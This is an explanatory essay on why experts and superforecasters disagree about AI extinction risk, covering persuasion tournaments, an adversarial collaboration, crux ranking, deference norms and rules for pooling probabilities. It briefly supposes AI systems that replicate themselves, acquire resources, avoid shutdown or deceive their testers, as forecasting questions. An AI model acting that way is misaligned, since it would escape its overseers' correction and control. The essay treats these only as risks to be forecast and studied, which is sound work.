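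The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. For an AI catastrophe short of extinction that kills at least roughly 800 million people, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every extinction risk, but the gap was widest for AI. Four months of discussion did little to narrow it, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views.

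The two groups often agreed about the near future. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, so their records so far give little reason to prefer either group's figure for 2100.

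Some readers thought the tournament hadn't given participants a fair chance to persuade each other. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. Damien Laird wrote that teams commented less over the months. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although the institute says its experts included well-published AI researchers.

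### Eight weeks of argument

The institute designed its second project partly to test these objections. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together, usually with a neutral umpire. Each side has to describe the other's position fairly, and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the project in December 2025.

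The researchers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The concerned group were AI-safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The organisers expected all of them to give a figure above 10%.

For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each of them also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might settle their disagreement. The organisers moderated about 35 of these calls and stepped in when forum discussions became combative. Most of the sceptics attended question-and-answer sessions with AI-risk experts from organisations including DeepMind.

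The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that began before 2100 and lasted at least a million years, with the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year throughout.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast, start | 0.10% | 25% |
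| Median forecast, end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean forecast, start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean forecast, end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range, end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Five sceptics raised their forecasts on reflection, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The group's median rose slightly, while its mean fell. In the concerned group, six members lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one, but the sceptics' arguments don't seem to have been the main reason.

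Three of the six cited how governments and the public were responding to AI as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, regulators were beginning to react, and many leading figures in AI had signed a public statement about the danger. One participant halved a forecast of 60%, partly because a coordinated slowdown now looked more likely. Another, who went from 21% to 18%, had thought harder about regulation, which had barely featured in the original estimate, so the project may have helped improve that forecast. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one now thought that AI might take over without causing an existential catastrophe, and one gave no explanation.

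The institute did not follow any similar people who read the news that spring but stayed out of the debate, so we can't tell whether the concerned group's median would have fallen by five points without it.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement, one of which was that the participants hadn't engaged properly or didn't understand each other. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, that killing everybody is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The concerned participants gave much the same list for the sceptics' case. The sceptics could also explain why the concerned participants thought that AI was advancing quickly, that nobody knew how to make it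 safe, and that competition would make companies careless.

The researchers call this moderate evidence that the disagreement was not simply a failure to communicate, which seems about right. People can learn to recite an opponent's three best arguments without seeing why a sensible person finds them convincing. The researchers also judged for themselves how similar the lists were, and some participants complained that the other side still misunderstood them. A stricter test would mix genuine summaries with opponents' imitations and ask each camp to tell them apart.

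The median sceptic did more than twice as many hours of work as the median concerned participant. The sceptics' preparation included Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and other material that staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, had recommended. If the sceptics had disagreed because they hadn't seen the case for concern, they should have changed their views more than they did.

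### How the project ranked cruxes

The two sides might also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen soon. If so, they should have been able to find good cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger dispute. The participants and organisers suggested about 250 events that might happen by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions, on which participants spent about ten minutes each, and then wrote four versions that were more careful and took about an hour each.

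For each question, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers worked out the chance of a catastrophe if it didn't, using the rule that the two possibilities must average back to the original forecast. Their example is a concerned participant who starts at 25% and considers an event that has a 20% chance of happening. Her forecast will be 6.2% if it happens and 29.7% if it doesn't:

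0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A consistent forecaster can't expect evidence to raise or lower her forecast on average, because if she did, she should have changed it already. She can still expect it to change. In the example, her forecast will either fall by 18.8 points or rise by 4.7, and the average size of the change is about 7.5 points.

The researchers ranked questions by how much their answers would reduce a person's uncertainty. A standard measure of the uncertainty in a forecast p is its entropy:

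H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is zero for someone who is certain either way and highest for someone at 50%. With logarithms to base 10, the participant in the example starts at 0.2442. After she learns the answer, her expected uncertainty is 0.2 × H(6.2%) + 0.8 × H(29.7%), which is 0.2315. The question therefore removes 0.0127, or about 5% of what she would learn from being told whether the catastrophe will happen. So a question can move a forecast by several points and still leave most of the uncertainty. On this measure, the best question scored about 5% for the median concerned participant and almost 10% for the median sceptic.

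Here are four of the events, with the median answers from each group:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned | Chance of the event: sceptics | Risk of catastrophe if it happens: concerned | Risk of catastrophe if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Major powers at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
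| An accepted theoretical way to make AI safe | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| An enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% | 0.09% |

Both groups gave the theoretical solution a 5% chance, but it would have reduced the concerned group's median from 25% to 2% and left the sceptics' unchanged. The sceptics doubted the theory that made AI look dangerous, so they saw little value in a theoretical remedy. The groups' five best questions didn't overlap, except that each group was interested in whether its own peers would change their minds.

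The median member of each group would learn nothing from the answers to six of the questions. One was whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030, and another was whether the government would require tests of AI systems before their release. Growth and testing may still matter. Several participants remarked that 4% growth has precedents and needn't involve AI, so a question about faster growth might have mattered more. The researchers also acknowledge that, with only 11 people on each side, small differences between questions may be due to chance.

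To find questions that would bring the sides closer together, the researchers paired sceptics with concerned participants and estimated how far apart each pair would be once they knew the answer. The ideal crux is one where people disagree only about whether the event will happen. Suppose one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and another at 40%, but both would put it at 90% if AI transformed the economy by 2030 and at less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree because one gives that transformation a 1% chance and the other 44%. By 2030 they will know whether it happened, and they will agree almost completely.

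The real participants found no crux like this. Their best one was whether METR (an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would find such abilities. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold. A negative one would reassure the concerned group somewhat, since years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. For the median pair, the expected gap would shrink by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. Even after a positive finding, the median forecasts would be 1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group, because most of the dispute is about what such abilities would lead to.

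These results leave open the possibility that events before 2030 could settle much of the disagreement. The researchers never asked what people would believe if several surprising things happened together, which would probably change their forecasts more than any one of those things alone. They may also have missed better questions. The sceptics' forecasts barely moved partly because of arithmetic. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

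The two sides may have imagined different events when they read the same question. People who think AI is dangerous might imagine a system that resists powerful governments' attempts to turn it off, while skeptics might imagine an event that technically fits the wording but worries nobody.

### Longer horizons and different starting points

The project's remaining explanations were that the sides had different long-term expectations or deeper differences in worldview. Both seem partly true.

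Almost everyone expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought that physical abilities would matter too, and that many tasks would still need people.

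The sceptics put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These figures are much closer than 0.12% and 20%, which the researchers take as evidence that the sides disagree a lot about timing. However, the question also covered more kinds of harm, including a halving of the population and a fall in average well-being below four out of ten, so we can't tell how much of the agreement came from the longer period and how much from the wider definition. Another question helps separate the two a little, because it used a less severe outcome but only covered the period before 2100. The median forecasts that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before then were 1% and 32%. That gap is narrower in relative terms, but still very wide.

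People who forecast a 1% risk can still take it seriously. Several sceptics described their own figures as worryingly high, and one thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. Two experts can therefore disagree by a factor of 25 about the risk and still want similar policies.

The two groups' worldviews differed mostly in their starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Each group could describe the other's starting point well but still thought it was the wrong one. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for forecasting.

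### Sorting the disputes by type of premise

One way to check whether these 22 people were typical is to look at what others have said in public. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests have included many prominent AI researchers and executives. The figures here come from the September 2026 revision of the study, which they first released in December 2025.

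Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and a third model compared their work with the source and produced a final version. The models labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for premises that contradicted each other. On existential risk, they found 7,526 pairs of incompatible conclusions. Within each pair, they identified the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled another one.

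| Type of premise (existential risk) | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests spent much of their time discussing current facts but seldom disagreed about them. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, thinks the danger is overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks advanced AI is impossible to control. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

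The pattern was similar for AI's effect on jobs, where nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. In arguments about AI companions, values and definitions seemed to matter more, because people disagreed about what counts as a genuine relationship. But there were too few of these conclusions for the difference to be statistically significant.

The study supports the idea that people who argue about AI extinction mostly want the same thing and disagree about how the world works. But the models may have underestimated conflicts over values, since they had to infer the more than 40% of value judgements that speakers left unstated. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. They had already reviewed an earlier version's output for the same 30 interview summaries, so a fresh sample would have been a harder test. The check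 also didn't cover the models' comparisons between speakers.

Rosenberg and colleagues found disagreement over how far to trust a long theoretical argument, which also has no obvious place in the five categories. Two people can accept every premise of such an argument and still disagree about whether to believe its conclusion.

### Why so little changed

It seems clear that the two camps did not copy each other. People spent weeks with opponents who gave very different figures, yet barely moved towards those figures, whereas the students in Zurich moved towards one another after seeing only a few numbers. This is reassuring for anyone who worried that a debate between the camps would produce a false consensus.

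Each camp's 11 members may have provided far fewer than 11 independent judgements. Those in the concerned group may have shared assumptions that they picked up from the same colleagues and reading, although their final forecasts still ranged from 2.4% to 55%. Most of the sceptics came from the small community of superforecasters. The project's results don't show how many fewer, because any copying within the camps would mostly have happened before the project began.

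A second reading is that participants' beliefs didn't depend on the reasons they exchanged. Someone may worry about AI because she trusts certain people or has a gloomy temperament, and think of arguments afterwards. Refuting those arguments wouldn't change her mind. Rosenberg and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and it fits the fact that both sides could recite arguments that didn't persuade them. But a person can also understand an argument, consider it honestly and find it weak. To tell the difference, researchers could ask participants beforehand how much their forecast depends on each reason, then see whether the forecast changes when they give one up.

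The evidence may also be too weak to bring people with such different starting points together. Suppose both sides see a piece of evidence that they agree is three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the concerned participant goes from 20% to 43% and the sceptic from 0.12% to 0.36%. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to more than 42, even though they agree on what the evidence shows. To take the sceptic to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 208 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't, and few arguments about the future are nearly that strong.

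This last explanation accounts for most of what happened without assuming that anyone was dishonest or stubborn. But it doesn't explain why the starting points were so far apart, and social influence could easily be part of the reason.

The way the organisers chose participants also made persuasion look harder than it may be in general. They recruited people with firm, opposing views. The sceptics' forecasts had stayed low in a tournament full of arguments for concern, so the group excluded anyone those arguments had persuaded. The organisers weren't looking for people with forecasts between 1% and 10%, who might have been easier to persuade, although some took part anyway. The first forecasts went as high as 3% among the sceptics and as low as 4% in the concerned group.

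To find the concerned participants, the organisers started with recommendations from Open Philanthropy's staff, then searched more widely for reputable researchers. This was a sensible way to find people who could explain the case well, but it probably favoured those the funder's staff already knew and respected. Eleven people recruited this way can show what a serious debate looks like, but their median isn't a reliable estimate of what AI-safety researchers generally believe.

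Adversarial collaborations in other subjects don't often change people's minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports a survey of 29 scholars who had completed one. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. The survey left out people who gave up halfway, so these figures may overstate how often beliefs change. Those scholars could also run a study together and see whose prediction came true, whereas most of the questions in the AI project won't resolve until 2030.

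## Stating reasons, confidence and deference in everyday research

Rosenberg and colleagues had eight weeks, a team of moderators and 22 participants to find out who believed what, and why. Most opinions about AI risk form without that help, as people read papers and blog posts and talk to their colleagues, and nobody collects their first estimates in private. Someone who reads that human-level AI "will probably arrive by 2035" often can't tell whether the author studied the question for a year or heard the date from a colleague.

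Several people in and around the AI-safety field have proposed habits that would make this clear. Writers and speakers can adopt them without an organiser, and together they amount to a procedure with five steps:

1. Give the conclusion first, and say how confident you are in it.
2. Say which reasons actually carry the conclusion, as opposed to merely supporting it.
3. Say how much of the evidence you checked, and how carefully.
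4. Report your independent impression separately from your all-things-considered view.
5. Name the people you defer to, and say on which points.

### Where the steps come from

The advice on confidence, reasons and checking comes from *Reasoning transparency*, which Muehlhauser (2017) wrote while working for the funder Open Philanthropy. He wanted readers of any analysis to be able to work out how far it should change their minds. A word such as "likely" is enough for a minor claim, but an important one may need a probability, because words like "plausible" mean different things to different readers. The writer can also say how firm the probability is. For example, Open Philanthropy once put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at no less than 10% "with moderate robustness" and no less than 1% "with high robustness". Presumably its staff could imagine learning something that would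 lower their estimate below 10%, but hardly anything that would lower it below 1%.

Muehlhauser uses his own reports to show what it means to say which reasons matter most. In his report on insomnia treatments, he makes clear that his conclusions depend almost entirely on randomised trials. In his report on carbohydrates and obesity, he also relied most on trials but didn't make that clear, so a reader could easily have thought that he gave all the evidence similar weight. Similarly, someone who supports a forecast with trends in computing power, a survey and an analogy with evolution should say which of the three would change the forecast if it were wrong.

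He lists the kinds of support a writer may have for a claim, from careful study of research the writer is qualified to judge, through quick skimming, to a vague impression from conversations. He introduced one claim about sleep monitors with "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", wording that would be rare in a journal article. He also told readers of his report on consciousness that he had accepted its four main assumptions before he began, so that they wouldn't mistake those assumptions for findings.

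*Independent impressions* (Aird, 2021) set out the norms for keeping the two kinds of view apart. Aird suspected that an unrecoverable dystopia might be more likely than human extinction, but few people who had thought hard about such risks agreed. He therefore moved his overall view towards theirs and used it to guide his career. He still sometimes reported his own impression, because he feared that the communities he belonged to would otherwise become too certain and too uniform. According to the EA Forum, people rarely used the distinction until about 2017, when Katja Grace, the lead author of the AI Impacts survey, published several posts applying it.

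The norm of naming sources is newer. Clarke (2022) complained in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* that people had started asking one another for their timelines without asking how anyone had arrived at them. He suggested some honest answers. Someone might say that she put her own numbers into a published forecasting model after half an hour's thought, or that she defers to Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a long report on the subject, because Cotra seems to have thought about it most. Someone else might admit that he has no view of his own and doesn't know whom to trust.

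A researcher who followed all five steps might write: "I put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 15%. That is my own impression, and it depends mostly on my doubt that companies will notice when a system deceives its testers. I have read the main experiments closely but only skimmed the criticisms. Forecasters with good records give much lower figures, so I would use 6% if I had to make a decision. I assumed that human-level AI will arrive by 2040 because my supervisor thinks so, and I haven't looked into it." A critic would then know which experiments to dispute and that arguing with the writer about 2040 would be pointless.

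### Counting the same opinion three times

Suppose Dana thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will take over most AI research by 2030. She then hears that an expert believes it will. She trusts the expert moderately, and thinks the expert would be three times as likely to say this if it were true as if it were false. Under Bayes' rule, she multiplies her odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio. Her odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

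Over the next week, two colleagues tell Dana the same thing. Both heard it from the same expert, but neither mentions this. If Dana treats all three reports as independent, she multiplies her odds by three each time:

1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%. But the two colleagues only repeated what Dana already knew, so she should have stayed at 25%. One copy would have taken her to 50%, and three to 90%. If she tells other people "75%" without explaining where it came from, they will think she has much stronger evidence than the expert had.

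If the colleagues had named their source, Dana could have avoided the mistake. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher on AI alignment, recommends naming sources in *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), and points out that doing so also helps keep bad information from spreading. Someone who hears only that a drug causes brain bleeds can do little to check the claim. If the speaker names the study, a listener who knows that the study's analysis was botched can say so.

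Clarke suspected that everything people knew about AI timelines came from about ten people, and he launched a survey to find out whom they deferred to. Benson-Tilsen (2025) argues in *The problem of graceful deference* that most of the resources for reducing extinction risk now depend on the presumption that human-level AI will arrive within a decade. He thinks this presumption is somewhat overconfident and that fewer people have reached it for themselves than it appears. If the others named the person they were deferring to, he could argue with that person instead of with what he calls "an amorphous unaccountable ooze".

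People can only name the sources they know they are relying on. A commenter on Clarke's post warned that deference can look like reasoning. When an admired colleague gives technical reasons why AI is ten years away, a listener may think the reasons persuaded her when her regard for the colleague did. She also hears only the arguments that happen to reach her, so it might help to ask whether the colleague would have mentioned the counterarguments. Benson-Tilsen's *Tools for deferring gracefully* gives other signs that people may be deferring: they can't remember the arguments for a claim, can't say what would change their minds, or feel nervous about saying the opposite.

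### What researchers have tested

Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure. Muehlhauser recommends his norms from experience, and Aird, Clarke and Benson-Tilsen argue for theirs without experiments.

Stating confidence as a number is the practice with the best evidence behind it. Friedman and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, took 888,328 forecasts of world events and rounded them to a few broad categories, similar to those expressed by words such as "likely". Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, so the exact numbers contained real information. But the questions resolved soon, and a difference between 14% and 17% may mean nothing in a forecast for 2100.

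The evidence on giving reasons comes from the laboratory experiments on rationales, which were mostly encouraging but few. Support for separating impressions from overall views comes from the theory of information cascades and the experience of panels that collect first estimates privately. But those panels have an organiser, which everyday research usually lacks, and an author who has known a famous colleague's estimate for years may not be able to tell what she would think without it. Several of Aird's commenters doubted that people could keep their impressions and overall views separate for long.

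The double-counting example shows that naming sources would help an ideal reasoner, but not that real readers would use the information. Researchers could easily test this by showing people three posts that repeat one forecast, naming the common source for half of the readers, and checking whether those readers end up less confident than the rest.

### What the norms cost

People who have to give reasons may invent them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

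In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen describes conversations about using genetic technology to choose children's traits. People object that it will increase inequality, for example, and when he answers this, they think of another objection. He suspects that many of them oppose the technology because others do, but are embarrassed to say so. He considers this kind of deference a sensible default for someone who hasn't studied the question.

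Benson-Tilsen includes himself in this criticism. When people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he gave an elaborate account of how it would help control AI. He now wishes he had begun by saying that he did it mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI safety, was working on it, and because it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics. A reader objected that it is healthy for people to offer the best arguments for their position, even when those arguments aren't what convinced them, and suggested giving both the real cause and the best argument. Benson-Tilsen agreed. Readers who know that the argument isn't what convinced the author won't expect him to change his mind when it fails.

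Asking for reasons also favours articulate people. An engineer with twenty years' experience may have a sound hunch that a safety test is worthless but be unable to explain it, while a graduate student can argue for the test at length. Some communities make this worse by expecting people to give up any belief they can't defend in debate. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that someone in this position can politely name a person they trust on the subject and say that anyone who wants to change their mind should debate that person instead. This is fair to a prominent figure who wants followers, but Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that it is hard on someone who once wrote a blog post that became popular.

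Stating reasons also takes time. Muehlhauser's extreme example is the charity evaluator GiveWell's review of a malaria charity, which has 125 endnotes and supports nearly every substantive claim. He thinks this is more work than most analysts should do. Time pressure is greatest for people who expect powerful AI soon. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, explains in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that somebody who expects it within two years may think there is no time to write. But a researcher who has adopted someone else's predicted date can name that person in a sentence, so lack of time is a weaker excuse for omitting the name than for omitting endnotes.

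### Whether to defer at all

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that people should defer far more than they do. Lewis imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have discussed every feature of one tree. Adam is 80% sure it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. Oliver knows nothing about trees, but he knows that the two are equally reliable. He has no reason to favour either, so he should say 60%. If Adam and Beatrice had the same argument about 10,000 trees, Oliver would do better by splitting the difference each time than by always leaning towards one of them. Adam and Beatrice also know they are equally reliable, so they should say 60% too. Philosophers call this the equal-weight view.

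Lewis argues that Adam's 80% already reflects what he knows about the leaves, so averaging the two figures uses that knowledge, and moving the average back towards 80% would count it twice. On most questions, many other people are at least as well informed as we are, and Lewis thinks our own opinion should count for no more than any one of theirs.

He also asks people who think the experts are biased why they are any better themselves. Economists may have political prejudices, but so do amateurs, who also know less economics. Someone who believes she has found an argument the experts missed can show it to them. If they hardly change their minds, the argument was probably weaker than she thought.

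Averaging can go badly wrong when people have different evidence, as Lewis concedes with an example from Hal Finney, a computer scientist. Two coins have landed heads. You see one and I see the other, and each of us reports a 50% chance that both are heads. Either of us would have said 0% after seeing tails, so we can both conclude that the chance is 100%, although our average is 50%. Adam and Beatrice could split the difference because they had already told each other everything they had noticed about the tree. Two AI researchers who have run different experiments need to exchange results before they average their estimates.

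There is also a good case for researchers reasoning for themselves. To defer, they have to know who the experts are, which can require knowledge of the subject. As Lewis points out, in the early 1940s specialists in explosives would probably have denied that anyone could soon build a vastly more powerful bomb, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. With AI risk, a newcomer has to choose between machine-learning researchers, AI-safety researchers and superforecasters, who disagree by large factors and have no record of forecasting such catastrophes. Lewis advises having little confidence in any answer in such cases. That seems right, but it gives very little help to someone who has to decide what to work on.

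A borrowed number is also hard to revise. Suppose Dana adopts a colleague's date of 2035, which depends on companies building data centres at the present rate. If construction slows, the colleague will move the date, but Dana won't know to do the same.

The most important objection is that if everyone defers, nobody discovers anything. Lewis accepts this too, and recommends that people keep two figures, one based on their own reasoning and an overall one that also takes account of other people's views. A researcher can then develop her own theory and argue for it in public, while admitting that she is probably wrong and the consensus probably right. He thinks the first figure is usually the more useful one to publish, and that the second is mostly for private use. So the disagreement is more about what researchers should believe and do than about what they should write down.

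Lewis was writing about the effective altruism and rationalist communities, where many people who work on AI risk first encountered the arguments about it. He thought their members were too ready to dismiss outside experts and, at the same time, too deferential to a few admired figures of their own.

### Wei Dai's objection

Benson-Tilsen's main example of harmful deference is deference to Yudkowsky, whom he calls the best strategic thinker on the risk of extinction from AI in *The problem of graceful deference*. He thinks the people who followed Yudkowsky put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous systems. He writes that they could have avoided this without deferring any less if they had said openly that they were deferring.

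Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, objected in the comments that they should have judged for themselves. Dai had thought at the time that several of Yudkowsky's strategic decisions were obvious mistakes. One was assuming that a small team could win a race to build AI while also doing the work to make it safe. Another was pursuing this without worrying enough that other people would try to do the same. Dai argued that people who were about to spend their careers on AI safety could have become experts on these questions first, even if it may be impossible to become an expert on everything.

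Benson-Tilsen replied that Dai had misread his post, which was a complaint about deference, and that he had told dozens of newcomers to defer less. In an earlier post, *Dangers of deference*, he had urged readers "to think as though thinking matters". But he said each of Dai's questions could take up a whole career, so some deference would remain, and he wanted to make it less harmful. Dai answered that the post had said people didn't have to stop deferring, and he still wanted to know why so many had deferred when they could have investigated.

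Dai's objection is strong even if he misunderstood the post. If forty researchers announce that they are following Yudkowsky's strategy, outsiders will correctly count one opinion instead of forty, but all forty researchers will still make the same mistake if that opinion is wrong. But forty people can't each spend ten years on every strategic question. They could divide the questions up, so that three or four people examine each one independently and everybody else openly defers to them.

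### Why a field may want people to back unlikely ideas

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, explained why a scientific community can do better if some members work on theories that most members think are wrong. Suppose 20 researchers can choose between two techniques for making AI safe. The more promising technique has a 55% chance of success if all 20 work on it, and a 50% chance if only ten do. The less promising one has a 20% chance if ten people work on it. If the two succeed or fail independently, splitting the group evenly gives a 60% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.5 × 0.8), compared with 55% if the researchers all agree on which technique is more promising and all work on that one.

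Kitcher pointed out that a selfish wish for credit can improve how researchers divide themselves between techniques. If 20 people share the credit for the promising technique, each has an expected share of 2.75%. One of them would do better to switch to the other technique and work on it alone, even with only a 5% chance of success, because she would keep all the credit.

Aird's readers also discussed whether people should choose their research by their impressions or by their overall views. One commenter argued that if everyone followed their own impression, the community's work would be spread roughly as its combined beliefs suggest it should be. If everyone adopted the same overall view, too many might work on whatever the group thought most likely. People also tend to be more motivated when they see for themselves why their work matters. Aird replied that talent matters too. If Alice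 thinks one problem is the most important and Bob thinks another is, but each is better suited to the other's problem and respects the other's judgement, they should probably swap. He added that people who share an overall view can still deliberately spread their efforts.

Too much communication can also destroy useful variety. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Kevin Zollman (2007) simulated scientists choosing between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that might be better or worse. Each scientist always used the method that currently looked better and shared the results with certain colleagues. When each scientist heard from only a few others, the group took longer to agree but was more likely to settle on the better method.

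Scientists who pool their results can all abandon a better method by chance, as a small example shows. An old method works 50% of the time. A new one works 60% of the time, but the scientists know only that its rate is either 60% or 40%. Four of them start out slightly optimistic about the new method, and each tries it ten times. If they pool their 40 results, they have about a 7% chance of seeing more failures than successes. All four then go back to the old method, and since nobody tries the new one again, they never discover their mistake. If they work separately, each has about a 17% chance of being misled, but all four are misled only about once in 1,300 times. Anyone who carries on with the new method can convince the others later.

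Zollman (2010) suggested in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* that this had happened in medicine. In 1954, a large study failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs, and for decades most researchers ignored the possibility that bacteria cause ulcers. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that they do. In Zollman's simulations, stubborn scientists kept working on an idea after bad early results, which could preserve variety just as limited communication could. But combining the two did harm, because the group then stayed divided for too long.

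*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied the size of the group, the amount of data and the difference between the methods, and showed that Zollman's result holds only in some settings. Limited communication helped when the problem was hard, with few scientists, little data and methods of nearly equal quality. In easier cases it mostly slowed people down. If the four scientists in the example each tried the new method 100 times, their pooled results would mislead them less than once in 10,000 times, so keeping them apart would have almost no benefit.

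Sharing results freely can hinder some research on AI risk, but not all of it. A new safety technique may be only slightly better than an old one and tested in only a few small experiments, so one discouraging result could put everyone off it. But researchers can often run an automated test thousands of times, and they would gain nothing by keeping those results from one another. The scientists in Zollman's model also exchange only data, whereas real scientists exchange conclusions too, which are easier to count twice. A field can therefore publish its results freely and still pay a few people to continue with an approach that most of their colleagues have given up on.

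## Combining many probabilities into one

Experts in a field that encourages them to pursue different ideas will give a wide range of answers to a survey. Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The combined figure can be 15.2%, 4.0% or 0.9% depending on the pooling rule, so whoever chooses the rule strongly influences the result.

### Four rules and one panel

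The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts, here 76.1% / 5 = 15.2%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end leaves 1%, 5% and 20%, which average 8.7%.

The geometric mean of odds takes a little more work. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so the five answers become odds of 1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 19, 1 to 4 and 1 to 1. The organiser multiplies the n odds together and takes the nth root:

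pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

Here the product is 1 to 7,516,476. Its fifth root is 1 to 23.7, a probability of 4.0%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds (the log-odds) and converting back gives the same answer.

| Rule | All five experts | Without the 50% expert | Without the 0.1% expert | If 0.1% becomes 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.2% | 6.5% | 19.0% | 15.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 8.7% | 3.0% | 12.5% | 8.7% |
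| Median | 5.0% | 3.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 1.9% | 9.7% | 0% |

The mean depends mostly on the expert who says 50%, because she contributes 10 of the 15.2 percentage points. The expert who says 0.1% could say one in a billion instead and the mean would hardly change. His answer has a large effect on the geometric mean of odds. If he said 0.0001%, as the most sceptical participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate did, the pooled figure would fall from 4.0% to 1.0%.

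The median depends only on the expert in the middle, so one wild answer can't distort it. However, it can jump when a panel has two camps. If six experts say 0.1% and five say 25%, the median is 0.1%. If two more experts join and say 25%, the median becomes 25%, although nobody has changed their mind.

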